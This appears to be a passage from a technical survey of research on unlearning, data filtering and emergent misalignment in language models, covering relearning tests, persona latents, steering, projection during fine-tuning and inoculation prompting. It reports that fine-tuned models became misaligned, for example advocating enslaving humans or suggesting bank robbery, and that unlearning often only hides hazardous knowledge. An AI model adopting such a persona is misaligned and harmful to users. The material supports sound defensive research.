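Unlearning more aggressively didn't solve the problem. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model was ruined for ordinary use, with its accuracy on knowledge it was supposed to keep down to 25%. Retraining still restored much of the knowledge of historical dates that RMU was meant to remove.

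Results differed for facts the model had learned only recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on made-up birth years for made-up people, then used unlearning methods to remove them. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and training on wrong answers, but stayed high for RMU. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of about 25%, so the first two methods removed most of the information. A model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, which confirms that knowing some of the birth years helps little in guessing the others.

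Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. They tested only one dataset of facts taught through fine-tuning, but the result suggests that unlearning methods may look more thorough on benchmarks that first teach a model fictional facts than they would on knowledge from the original training.

Retraining on some facts probably brings back others because an unlearning method hides them all in a similar way. RMU, for instance, pushes the model's activations on the whole subject toward one random vector, so weakening that response for some facts should weaken it for the rest. Deeb and Roger tested a harder case by making a model hide certain birthdays while still giving others. Its accuracy on the hidden ones was 35% before retraining and 83% after. A method that hid every fact in a different part of the network might still pass their test, so a low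 recovery rate doesn't prove removal. The test also doesn't work for a general skill such as programming, which doesn't divide into independent facts.

Later tests have mostly used the more familiar kind of retraining. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned models on the WMDP biosecurity questions themselves. The RMU model's score rose rapidly and eventually passed that of an ordinary model given the same training. When they switched on their conditional clamp only after training, the score rose only gradually. When the clamp was also active during training, the score stayed near chance for about seven passes through the questions before it began to recover. These runs measure how well the clamp resists new learning, but they don't show whether the old knowledge is still there.

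### Distilling the unlearned model into a new one

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model to closely imitate one that lacks certain knowledge removes that knowledge or mostly hides it. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's next-token probabilities on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically.

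The researchers then fine-tuned both models on Korean, and the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. The same happened with models that had learned arithmetic, where the unwanted skills were multiplication and division. Two models can therefore produce nearly the same outputs while only one still has the unwanted ability in its weights. The earlier training had targeted only the bilingual model's outputs, so the model could meet the target by suppressing Korean while retaining most of what it had learned of the language.

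Lee and colleagues also trained a new model, starting from random weights, to match the English-only model's outputs. This is called distillation. For each token, it minimizes

Σ p log(p/q)

where p is the probability the teacher gives to a possible next token and q is the probability the new model gives. The new model relearned Korean about as slowly as its teacher did. It had started with no hidden knowledge, and nothing in the teacher's outputs could have supplied any.

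A teacher model with none of the unwanted knowledge is rarely available in practice, so the experiments used models that had gone through RMU or one of two other unlearning methods. Distilling these into new models made relearning much slower, in some cases nearly as slow as in a model trained without the unwanted data. Distillation worked less well when the teacher was poor. For arithmetic, the RMU teacher kept 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the unwanted skills, while the teacher from the best method kept 80% and 1.3%. The model distilled from the RMU teacher was less resistant to relearning.

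Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version that only partly destroys the old one. It replaces the unlearned model's weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, then repairs the damage by distillation from the undamaged copy. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, each weight becomes 0.4 times its old value plus 0.06 times the noise. A higher α gives more resistance to relearning but makes the repair take longer. At the strongest settings, the result resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

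The loss of ability was more noticeable on WMDP. Lee and colleagues applied a milder version, with α = 0.25 and no noise, to Gemma 2 2B. This slowed relearning for both biosecurity and cybersecurity, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average. Some other methods had a similar tradeoff between lost ability and resistance to relearning. The repair used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original training, which may have been too little for the model to recover fully. A company that already distills its models to make them cheaper to run could add an unlearning step at little extra cost.

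### Leaving the knowledge out of training

The most direct way to prevent hidden knowledge is to leave it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text related to hazardous biology, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each.

Their full filter has two stages. The first keeps every document with fewer than two terms from a list of technical terms, and these documents make up more than 90% of the text. In the second, a small classifier checks the remaining documents and removes those that appear to be about the hazardous subject. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training. They also tried removing every document that the word list flagged, which discarded 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for a final, more specialized training stage.

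The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They scored at chance on a version of the biosecurity test that doesn't show the options together. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the hazardous-biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by earlier methods.

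The clearest contrast came when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on Wikipedia articles instead of biology papers. The filtered models' biosecurity scores didn't change, but the protection from Circuit Breakers, which redirects activations on hazardous text as RMU does, quickly failed. The models could hardly have learned so much specialist biology from Wikipedia, so most of the knowledge must have survived the edit. Almost any further training can disturb the suppression and restore the knowledge, whereas a model that never had it would need to learn it from somewhere.

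This resistance has limits. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training for someone with the necessary skills and hardware, though finding good data could be a bigger obstacle. Their models were also much weaker than other open models of similar size and had no chat training. A developer has to choose what to filter before training begins, so the method can't help with models that already exist.

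A filtered model can also use knowledge supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on biosecurity questions. Adding Circuit Breakers largely prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. A company that controls access to its model could make use of this weakness by giving only trusted biologists a database of the missing knowledge.

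Training on false information didn't add much protection. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite the hazardous papers to include errors and mixed the results into the training data. This seemed to slow relearning slightly, but fine-tuning filtered models on the false papers often raised their biosecurity scores. The papers may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

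Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behavior. Earlier researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, so a model that isn't trained on them won't learn it. A tendency such as toxicity doesn't depend on precise knowledge and can arise even when toxic text is removed, and a model may need examples of harmful behavior to recognize and avoid it.

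## Emergent misalignment: suppressing bad features or strengthening good ones

A model can pick up a harmful tendency from training data that contains no examples of it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and advocated enslaving humans. The researchers named this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. Bad advice has the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, and the model suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

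The usual test asks a model open-ended questions and has a second model score each answer from 0 to 100, once for alignment with human values and once for coherence. The misalignment rate is the share of answers that score below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold keeps gibberish from being counted as misaligned, but it also means that an edit can lower the rate just by making misaligned answers incoherent, so the share of incoherent answers matters too.

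### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They compared each latent's average activation before and after fine-tuning on bad data, using 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers. They then steered the original model with each of the 1,000 latents whose average activation had risen most. They kept the ten that most increased misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%.

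The most effective latent activates on quotes from morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts that tell a chat model to play a character without rules. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its vector made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. When asked to design a religion, for example, it proposed ritual sacrifice to keep followers subservient.

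Subtracting the vector made the misaligned models behave better. It almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information, according to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same research. Adding the vector to the original model strongly enough to make it misaligned also left some of its answers incoherent or cut off.

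To find out why training on bad advice raises a latent for villains, Wang and colleagues raised the latent in the original model and measured the model's prediction loss on the fine-tuning data. The loss fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Raising this latent is therefore an easy way for training to make bad answers more likely, but it also produces the villain's other behavior.

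Fine-tuning also makes some latents less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a blog post from December 2025, describes strengthening the 1,000 latents whose activation had fallen most, one at a time. Strengthening any of several latents made the misaligned models behave well again. The most effective was the latent whose activation had fallen most, which fires most strongly on the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Strengthening it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. All the other latents that reduced misalignment increased incoherence.

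Many of these latents can restore good behavior when strengthened, but subtracting them from the original model rarely made it misaligned. OpenAI therefore describes them as protective, and the toxic persona latents as drivers of misalignment.

### Finding raised and lowered latents in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried both suppressing bad features and strengthening good ones on the same misaligned models. They used four open chat models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. For each of three subjects (medicine, law and security), they fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful answers and another on good answers. Each training set had 5,400 examples. The harmful answers produced misalignment rates of 16.67% to 35.00%, and the good ones produced at most 0.42%.

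For each latent i, they then computed

shift_i = (average activation in the misaligned copy) − (average activation in the aligned copy)

Changes from training on medicine in general should appear in both copies and cancel out. For each domain, the researchers took the 200 latents with the largest positive shifts and the 200 with the largest negative shifts, read their labels, and hand-picked about 30 candidates per model.

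Most of the 400 latents had no obvious connection to alignment and fired on things like the structure of a prompt. But the same kinds of relevant latents appeared in all four models. Fine-tuning on harmful answers raised the activation of latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and lowered it for latents related to refusal, empathy, responding to a crisis and the assistant's identity.

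Choosing latents by hand can miss those whose labels sound harmless. Ranking them by change in activation may not be the best starting point either. In related research on a model that validated users when it shouldn't, OpenAI ranked latents by attribution, an estimate of how much each one contributes to a behavior. The top 100 by attribution included more latents that could steer the behavior than the top 100 by change in activation.

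### Making well-behaved models misaligned

Vetter and colleagues first added the candidates' vectors to the aligned copies. They sampled 240 answers for each setting, 30 to each of eight questions. The table gives the highest misalignment rate that a single latent produced with at most 10% of answers incoherent, next to the highest rate from fine-tuning.

| Model | Fine-tuning on harmful answers | Amplifying one latent | Candidates that induced misalignment |
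|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.00% | 62.08% | 9 of 29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.50% | 35.88% | 7 of 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.08% | 24.58% | 4 of 33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.67% | 16.25% | 5 of 25 |

The latent that produced the 62.08% result activates on attempts to jailbreak a model into an evil or uncensored character, much like the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o. Amplifying it made Gemma 3 generate cruel plans, sometimes labeled as hypothetical, and descriptions of itself as a harmful assistant. In the two smallest models, no single latent caused as much misalignment as fine-tuning had.

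As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 latents per model, drawn at random from the same raised groups. The highest misalignment rates for these latents averaged 0.06% in Gemma 2, 0.06% in Llama and 0.20% in Qwen, compared with 4.63%, 2.22% and 3.28% for the hand-picked latents. Picking latents by meaning helped, but a typical hand-picked latent still induced little misalignment. How much fine-tuning had raised a latent didn't predict how well it would induce misalignment.

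*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that misalignment, like other traits, rises with steering strength at first and then falls as the generated text degenerates.

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages to see what text the latents respond to. The strongest matches included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercive control, and sarcastic opinion pieces. Fine-tuning on these human-written pages did not reliably cause misalignment, even after the researchers reformatted them as answers to questions. But fine-tuning on new questions and answers that another model wrote based on the same pages produced a misalignment rate of up to 10.42% in Gemma 3. Similar pairs based on random pages reached 3.96%. Misalignment therefore seems to depend on both the subject of the examples and how they are written.

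### Comparing the two repairs

To repair the misaligned copies, Vetter and colleagues subtracted the latents that induce misalignment or strengthened latents that fine-tuning had lowered. The table shows, for each model, the latent whose subtraction worked best across the three domains.

| Model | Latent subtracted | Medicine | Law | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | AI colonization | 35.00% → 4.17% | 25.42% → 8.75% | 27.08% → 7.08% |
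| Gemma 2 9B | Megalomaniacal declarations | 27.50% → 0.42% | 16.67% → 0.42% | 18.75% → 0.83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 22.92% → 2.92% | 23.75% → 2.08% | 27.08% → 8.33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Exaggerated sarcastic praise | 20.74% → 4.17% | 21.25% → 5.00% | 26.67% → 11.67% |

One latent could therefore repair models that had gone wrong in three different ways, though less completely for security in Llama and Qwen. (The paper gives two starting rates for Qwen on medicine, 20.74% and 25.42%.)

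Strengthening lowered latents worked about as well. Vetter and colleagues report that it carried over to other domains in most cases, but they give exact figures only for medicine, and none for Gemma 3. The next table compares those figures with the best result from subtracting any one latent.

| Model | No repair | Best bad latent subtracted | Good latent strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.92% | 2.92% | 1.67% (assistant role claims) |
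| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.74% | 3.75% | 2.50% (safety and consent warnings) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.50% | 0.42% | 1.25% (polite uncertainty) |

Strengthening did slightly better in two models and subtraction in one, but each gap is only two or three answers out of 240, too few to say that either strategy is better. Vetter and colleagues also didn't match the strength of the two edits. A fair comparison would measure how much misalignment each edit removes when both have the same effect on unrelated text.

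Both strategies are probably somewhat less effective than these figures suggest. Vetter and colleagues tested several strengths on eight questions and reported the best result on those same questions, whereas Raj retested the chosen settings on new ones. Vetter and colleagues also used a model as the judge, although they cite another team's finding that the same judging method agreed with two human raters on 91% and 93% of answers.

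Neither repair was tested for its effect on knowledge or reasoning. Amplifying a model's latent for safety warnings might make it attach warnings to everything, and this evaluation would not penalize that. When O'Brien and colleagues amplified a refusal latent in Phi-3 Mini, the model lost a good deal of general ability even though it refused none of the test questions.

### Why a latent may work in only one direction

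In Gemma 3, subtracting the AI colonization latent repaired misalignment best overall, but this latent was the weakest of the nine at inducing it, reaching only 4.38%. The latent that had induced a rate of 62.08% was less effective at repairing the model trained on legal advice, where subtracting it left a rate of 16.25%. In Qwen, the latent that induced the most misalignment represents the idea that the end justifies the means. Subtracting it cut the rate to 4.17% in the model trained on medical advice, but only to 17.92% in the model trained on legal advice. In Gemma 2, however, the megalomania latent was the best at both inducing and repairing misalignment.

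One likely reason is that fine-tuning raises several latents that can each produce misalignment, so the others still produce it after one is removed, as with the several directions for refusal. Wang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona latent made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while a sarcasm latent did cause factual errors. Models trained on different bad data also misbehaved in different ways, and no single latent reproduced any model's full pattern.

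How much fine-tuning raised a latent is a poor guide to whether subtracting it will help. Qwen's end-justifies-the-means latent ranked 107th among raised latents for law and 645th for medicine, yet subtracting it worked much better for medicine. Subtraction also acts on tokens where the latent is inactive, so it does more than undo the rise. In Gemma 2, the strengths tried for repair (100 to 160) were about as large as those that made a well-behaved copy misaligned (100 to 180). An edit that large could improve answers by pushing the model toward an opposite tone, even if the latent had little to do with the original problem.

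Other researchers have looked for one direction behind all emergent misalignment. Anna Soligo and colleagues found directions with cosine similarities above 0.8 across different training sets. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo's team also found that ablating one such direction made many different misaligned models better behaved. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that a single direction suppressed misalignment from insecure code in four families of small models, though directions taken from one family did not give targeted control of another. But *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), which studied a different route to misalignment, found nearly perpendicular directions in different domains, so suppressing one would probably leave the others intact.

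### Why incoherent answers remained

Fine-tuning on harmful answers also made the models less coherent, and neither strategy generally fixed this. In the Gemma 2 copy trained on law, subtracting the megalomania latent nearly eliminated misaligned answers, but the share of incoherent answers rose from 12.92% to 13.33%. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the edits act specifically on misalignment. This is plausible because a latent for villainous boasting or polite caution should affect an answer's intent and tone more than whether it makes sense.

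They chose strengths by looking for the lowest misalignment rate among settings with incoherence below 10%, or close to its starting level if that was already higher. Among those settings, they didn't favor ones that made answers more coherent. Coherence still improved in some cases. For example, subtracting the sarcastic praise latent in the Qwen copy trained on security lowered incoherence from 17.92% to 7.50%.

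Incoherence mostly stayed about the same, so the repairs can't have worked mainly by turning malicious answers into gibberish. But that may explain some of the drop in misalignment in two of the copies trained on security. In Gemma 3, subtracting the AI colonization latent lowered misalignment by 20 points and raised incoherence from 3.75% to 10.00%. In Llama, subtracting the propagandistic praise latent lowered misalignment by almost 19 points and raised incoherence by 5 points.

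### More selective repairs

Vetter and colleagues ran random controls only for inducing misalignment, so their results don't show how much a random disturbance would have repaired it. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) included a random control for repair in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, but used a different edit. For each of three misaligned copies of Qwen2.5 3B, they found the five attention heads that moved activations most toward misalignment and replaced those heads' outputs with what the original model would have produced.

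| Training data | No repair | Five chosen heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Three of the five heads were the same in all three copies, and coherent answers became slightly more common. The test used only nine prompts. The method also requires running the original model alongside the misaligned one, and anyone who can do that could use the original instead. The result is more useful as evidence about where the misalignment comes from than as a practical fix.

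Strengthening can be selective too. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, computed an honesty direction u from Llama 3.3 70B's own honest and dishonest answers. They compared adding a constant vector with two edits that act only on tokens whose reading h·u is below a threshold m:

set to a target: h' = h + (s − h·u)u

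mirror: h' = h + 2a(m − h·u)u

If the threshold m is 2, the target s is 5 and a is 1, the target edit moves a reading of 1.9 to 5, while the mirror edit moves it to 2.1. This difference matters because ordinary text in Llama often had readings near or below the threshold. With honesty steering, the target edit lowered scores on ability tests, the mirror edit preserved them best, and adding the same vector to every token lowered them most.

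Herbster and colleagues then applied the same direction to a copy of Llama that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. On MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure, the copy's honesty score rose from 46.2% to 79.4% with the target edit and 74.6% with the mirror edit. A direction found before fine-tuning can still work afterward. But the edits also raised the original model's score from 53.6% to 81.2% and 75.5%, respectively, so they seem to make either model more honest rather than specifically reverse the effects of the fine-tuning. Herbster and colleagues also tested only the misaligned copy's honesty, not its overall misalignment rate.

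### Repair by further training

All of these edits work only while they are applied, because they leave the misaligned weights unchanged. Wang and colleagues also tried to reverse the misalignment in the weights through further fine-tuning. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and training it on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, however, some bad behaviors had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps of training on secure code.

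The health advice undid less of the earlier training than the secure code did. The toxic persona latent became less active but stayed above its original level, and the model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on good advice about another subject may therefore mostly suppress the broad misalignment but leave more of the narrow habit that caused it.

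## Removing a feature during fine-tuning instead of afterwards

The repairs in the previous section start from a model that is already misaligned. An engineer can also edit a model during fine-tuning, so that it learns something different from the same data, and then switch the edit off. Researchers have tried removing the directions for a bad persona during training, and also the reverse, evoking the bad behavior so that the model learns less of it.

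### Finding the persona before any harmful training

Researchers usually find directions for emergent misalignment by comparing a misaligned model with a well-behaved one. This doesn't show whether fine-tuning created the direction or used one that already existed. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the direction in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model that had had no harmful fine-tuning.

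The model first answered 12 questions in each of four fields (medicine, finance, sports and programming) under a neutral system prompt. Nadaf then fed each answer back to the model twice, once after a system prompt that described the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the writer as careful. At each layer, the difference was

δ = (average h with a reckless writer) − (average h with a careful writer)

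where both averages cover only the tokens of the answer. Those tokens were identical in the two readings, so δ reflects what the model had been told about the writer rather than what the writer said.

The differences pointed in several directions, so Nadaf kept the four directions that accounted for most of them instead of averaging them into one vector. These four span a four-dimensional subspace of the 5,120-dimensional activations. The subspaces for the four fields had an average overlap of 0.513, on a scale where 1 means identical and two random subspaces score about 0.0008. The model therefore represents a reckless doctor and a reckless programmer in partly the same way. A subspace shared by all four fields had an overlap of only 0.182 with one built from differences in writing style, so it mostly represents something other than tone.

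For the later experiments, Nadaf extracted and saved a separate persona subspace at each of three middle layers before starting any fine-tuning. The model had already been through ordinary chat training, so the persona could have come from that or from the original training on text.

### Projecting the persona out throughout fine-tuning

Nadaf fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice and, at every training step, changed the activations at the three layers to

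h' = h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are the persona directions at that layer, so the projection ablates up to four directions at once. The model had to fit the bad advice during training without using them. The projection was turned off during testing, so the results reflect what training had changed in the weights.

Ordinary fine-tuning made 27.7% of answers misaligned. Projecting out the persona subspace reduced this to none of 2,100 answers, while projecting out a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. The average coherence score rose from 85.9 to 96.3, so the reduction did not come from making answers incoherent. Misalignment also stayed low through a second pass over the training data (0.02%, compared with 25.3% without the projection) and for advice about extreme sports (0.0%, compared with 25.9%).

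The persona directions partly overlapped with the direction for the model's usual assistant character, so the projection might have worked by disrupting that character. Nadaf checked this by removing the overlap from the persona directions before projecting them out, and again found no misaligned answers.

The random control is less demanding than it looks, because activations extend much further along the persona directions than along random ones, so projecting out the persona is a larger edit. Nadaf acknowledges not having run a stricter control, which would remove other directions that the model uses equally heavily. The control also used only one random subspace, reused in three training runs.

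The opposite edit supports the result. Nadaf added the leading persona direction to the original model at each of the three layers, without fine-tuning. As the strength rose from 10% to 30% of an activation's typical length, the misalignment rate rose from 0.0% to 45.4%, and at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers in this range. At a strength of 50%, fewer than 5% of answers with the persona direction were still coherent.

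### Editing activations, gradients or weights

The projection above edits activations. An engineer can instead edit the gradient, which the training procedure uses to adjust each weight to reduce the loss. Projecting a direction out of the gradient blocks some of those adjustments without editing the activations. A third option is to let training finish and then edit the weights.

These edits can have very different effects even when they target the same directions. The table shows Nadaf's misalignment rates for three of them.

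| Edit | No edit | Persona subspace removed | Random subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Gradient, throughout fine-tuning | 26.7% | 26.6% | not given |
| Activations, only after fine-tuning | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |

The gradient edit stopped training from changing how much the attention and MLP output matrices wrote to the residual stream along the persona directions. The model became misaligned anyway, probably because training could still change activations in other directions, which later layers then turned into the persona. Allowing only the updates along the persona directions produced a misalignment rate of 11.5%, so those updates have some effect but are not the main cause.

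The gradient experiments trained only these matrices, while the activation experiments also trained several other kinds. Each edit therefore has to be compared with its own unedited baseline, and comparing the first two rows does not exactly isolate the effect of where the projection is applied.

Projecting out the persona after fine-tuning removed only 36% of the misalignment, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 52%. The model may have learned other ways to produce bad answers by then, or the projection may be a weaker edit when a model is generating text. Nadaf's data don't show which explanation is correct.

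Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, also found that ablation after training only partly removed misalignment. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice, then ablated a direction computed from the copy's own misaligned answers, which cut misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. They also built an "evil" vector from the original model. Adding it to that model made up to 11.5% of answers misaligned, but ablating it from the misaligned copy did not reduce misalignment.

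Ablating a direction taken from a different model can increase misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes two copies of OLMo 3.1 32B, one fine-tuned on insecure code and the other on bad medical advice. Ablating the medical copy's own direction made that copy less misaligned, but ablating the insecure-code copy's direction in the medical copy made it significantly more misaligned.

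### Why edits to the finished weights failed

Nadaf also tried three edits to the weights of models that were already misaligned. One subtracted the persona component from the change that fine-tuning had made to the weights. That component was only 0.3% of the total change, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment.

Another edit projected the persona directions out of the matrices that write to the residual stream. To test whether the tendency was gone or only hidden, Nadaf added the persona direction to the edited model's activations and looked for the lowest strength at which misaligned answers became more likely. Removing the tendency should have raised that threshold, but it was 15% of an activation's typical length both with and without the edit.

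Nadaf then repeated the original search for the persona on the edited model. About 97% of the persona subspace it found lay inside the space the edit had cleared. Other parts of the network presumably still wrote along those directions. Like a relearning test after unlearning, repeating the search can expose a tendency that an ordinary test would miss.

The failures do not rule out other weight edits. All three attempts used the same method to translate the persona directions into weight changes, and the resulting changes had little overlap with those that had caused the misalignment. Nadaf also evaluated the edited models using the probabilities they assigned to prewritten answers, and did not have them generate new ones.

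### What the projection may have removed

Projecting out the persona during training also eliminated the behavior that the training data taught. The ordinary fine-tuned model gave reckless answers to 90.2% of financial questions, and the model trained with the projection gave none. Nadaf had decided in advance that the projected model's rate should stay within 5 points of the ordinary model's, to show that the edit could prevent broad misalignment while still letting the model learn the narrow behavior.

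The loss of reckless financial advice is harmless in itself, but it raises doubts about what the edit did. Giving such advice may be part of the persona, in which case the two can't be separated. The projection may also have left the model unable to represent a bad character at all, so it might struggle, for example, to write a convincing villain.

Nadaf does not count the lost behavior as independent evidence, because both measurements use the same alignment score. An answer to a general question counts as misaligned if it scores below the usual cutoff of 30, and an answer to a financial question counts as reckless if it scores below 50. The projection raised the average alignment score from 34 to about 93. Any edit that raises scores that much on both sets of questions will bring both rates close to zero, regardless of how it changes the model internally.

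A model trained on good advice kept all of its trained behavior under the projection, but this is weak evidence that the projection preserves desired behavior. Good advice scores high on alignment, so an edit that raises alignment could hardly have made the model fail. A better test would be to have the model play a bad character and score how well it does. Nadaf did not run that test, or any test of general ability, on the model trained with the projection.

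A related experiment suggests that the loss could be real. Nadaf found a set of weight changes that several misaligned models had in common and blocked those changes while fine-tuning another model. This slightly reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers, but its score for depicting a bad author on request fell from 9.31 to 3.50. Blocking a random set of changes of the same size left that score at 9.56.

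Drake and Eberstadt found a much smaller drawback when the narrow behavior was writing insecure code. They projected a single persona direction out of Qwen2.5-32B's activations during LoRA training, then tested the model without the projection. The table gives the misalignment rates for three training runs.

| Training run | No projection | Persona projected out | Random direction projected out |
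|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.75% | 1.62% | 4.38% |
| Second | 5.12% | 0.75% | 4.50% |
| Third | 5.50% | 1.12% | 6.00% |

In the first run, 8.0% of the model's coherent code was insecure, compared with 10.4% after the random projection. Drake and Eberstadt measured this by examining the code, so it did not depend on the alignment score. The projection can therefore prevent most of the broad misalignment without erasing the narrow behavior, perhaps because writing insecure code depends less on a bad persona than giving reckless advice does. However, the direction came from models that were already misaligned, so this version of the method requires producing a misaligned model first.

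### Steering away can make misalignment worse

Subtracting a persona vector during training had the opposite effect from projecting it out when Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice, even though subtraction seems like a milder version of projection. These runs updated all the weights instead of using LoRA. The table gives average misalignment rates over three training runs for each model.

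| Model | No steering | Steered away from the persona | Steered along a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5% to 19.4% (range) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

Nadaf cites an earlier result in which the 7B model's misalignment rose from 24% to 51% in a single training run. The finding no longer depends on one run, because misalignment rose in all three runs at both sizes.

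Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensates for the steering. Suppose that fitting the bad advice requires a reading of 4 along the persona direction. If an engineer subtracts 3 throughout training, the weights have to produce a reading of 7 to end up at 4, and the reading rises to 7 once the steering stops. Projection doesn't have this effect, because it sets the reading to 0 whatever the weights produce, so producing a higher reading doesn't help the model fit the bad advice.

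By the same logic, adding the bad persona during training should protect the model. If the engineer supplies the reading of 4, training doesn't have to change the weights to produce it. Runjin Chen and colleagues had already used this method, called preventative steering, to keep models from acquiring unwanted traits. For this purpose, amplifying an undesired feature can work better than subtracting it.

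Drake and Eberstadt think the training data matters too. Insecure code never states a harmful intention, so the persona makes it easier to learn but isn't necessary, and training can find another way if the persona is blocked. Openly harmful medical advice may require the persona, so pushing against the persona leads training to compensate.

But Nadaf's financial-advice training data was also openly harmful, and projection still prevented misalignment. So the choice between subtraction and projection seems to matter more than the data, although Nadaf used LoRA and the medical runs did not. Testing both edits on the same data with the same training method would show whether the choice of edit explains the different results.

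### Inoculation prompting

A prompt can also supply the unwanted trait during training. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) adds a system prompt asking for that trait to the training examples, fine-tunes the model as usual, and then uses it without the prompt.

In the simplest experiment, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on math answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every example included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. When the prompt was about capitals instead, the model later stopped using capitals but still often answered in Spanish.

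Tan and colleagues attribute this to how surprising the training examples are to the model. Training raises the score of each correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives it. A Spanish word with a probability of 1% gets a push of 0.99, but only 0.05 if a prompt asking for Spanish has already raised its probability to 95%. The prompt makes Spanish unsurprising but not capital letters, so training mostly teaches the model to write in capital letters.

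The same method reduced emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code, examples of cheating at tasks, or unusual tastes in art and music caused much less misalignment when the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" was used during training. The model still learned the narrow behavior in each case. A prompt that described the coding task without mentioning flaws did not help.

Two other findings fit this explanation. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts that elicit more of the unwanted behavior before training tend to prevent more of it afterward. Developers can therefore compare prompts without a full training run. Nadaf measured how far the first training step shifted a model toward misaligned answers. An inoculation prompt reduced this shift about ten times as much as a scrambled version did,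 but the test did not continue to the end of training.

Drake and Eberstadt applied inoculation to the same insecure-code training they had used to test projection. Their prompt presented the code as a legitimate security exercise. In all three training runs, misalignment fell from about 5% to 0 of 800 answers, a larger reduction than projection had achieved. The coherent share of the model's code rose from 65% to 87%.

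However, the insecure share of that code fell from 27.8% to 9.7%, so this prompt also suppressed much of the narrow behavior. That makes sense if inoculation blocks whatever the prompt describes. Tan and colleagues' prompt described an evil assistant and contained nothing about code.

### When the trait comes back

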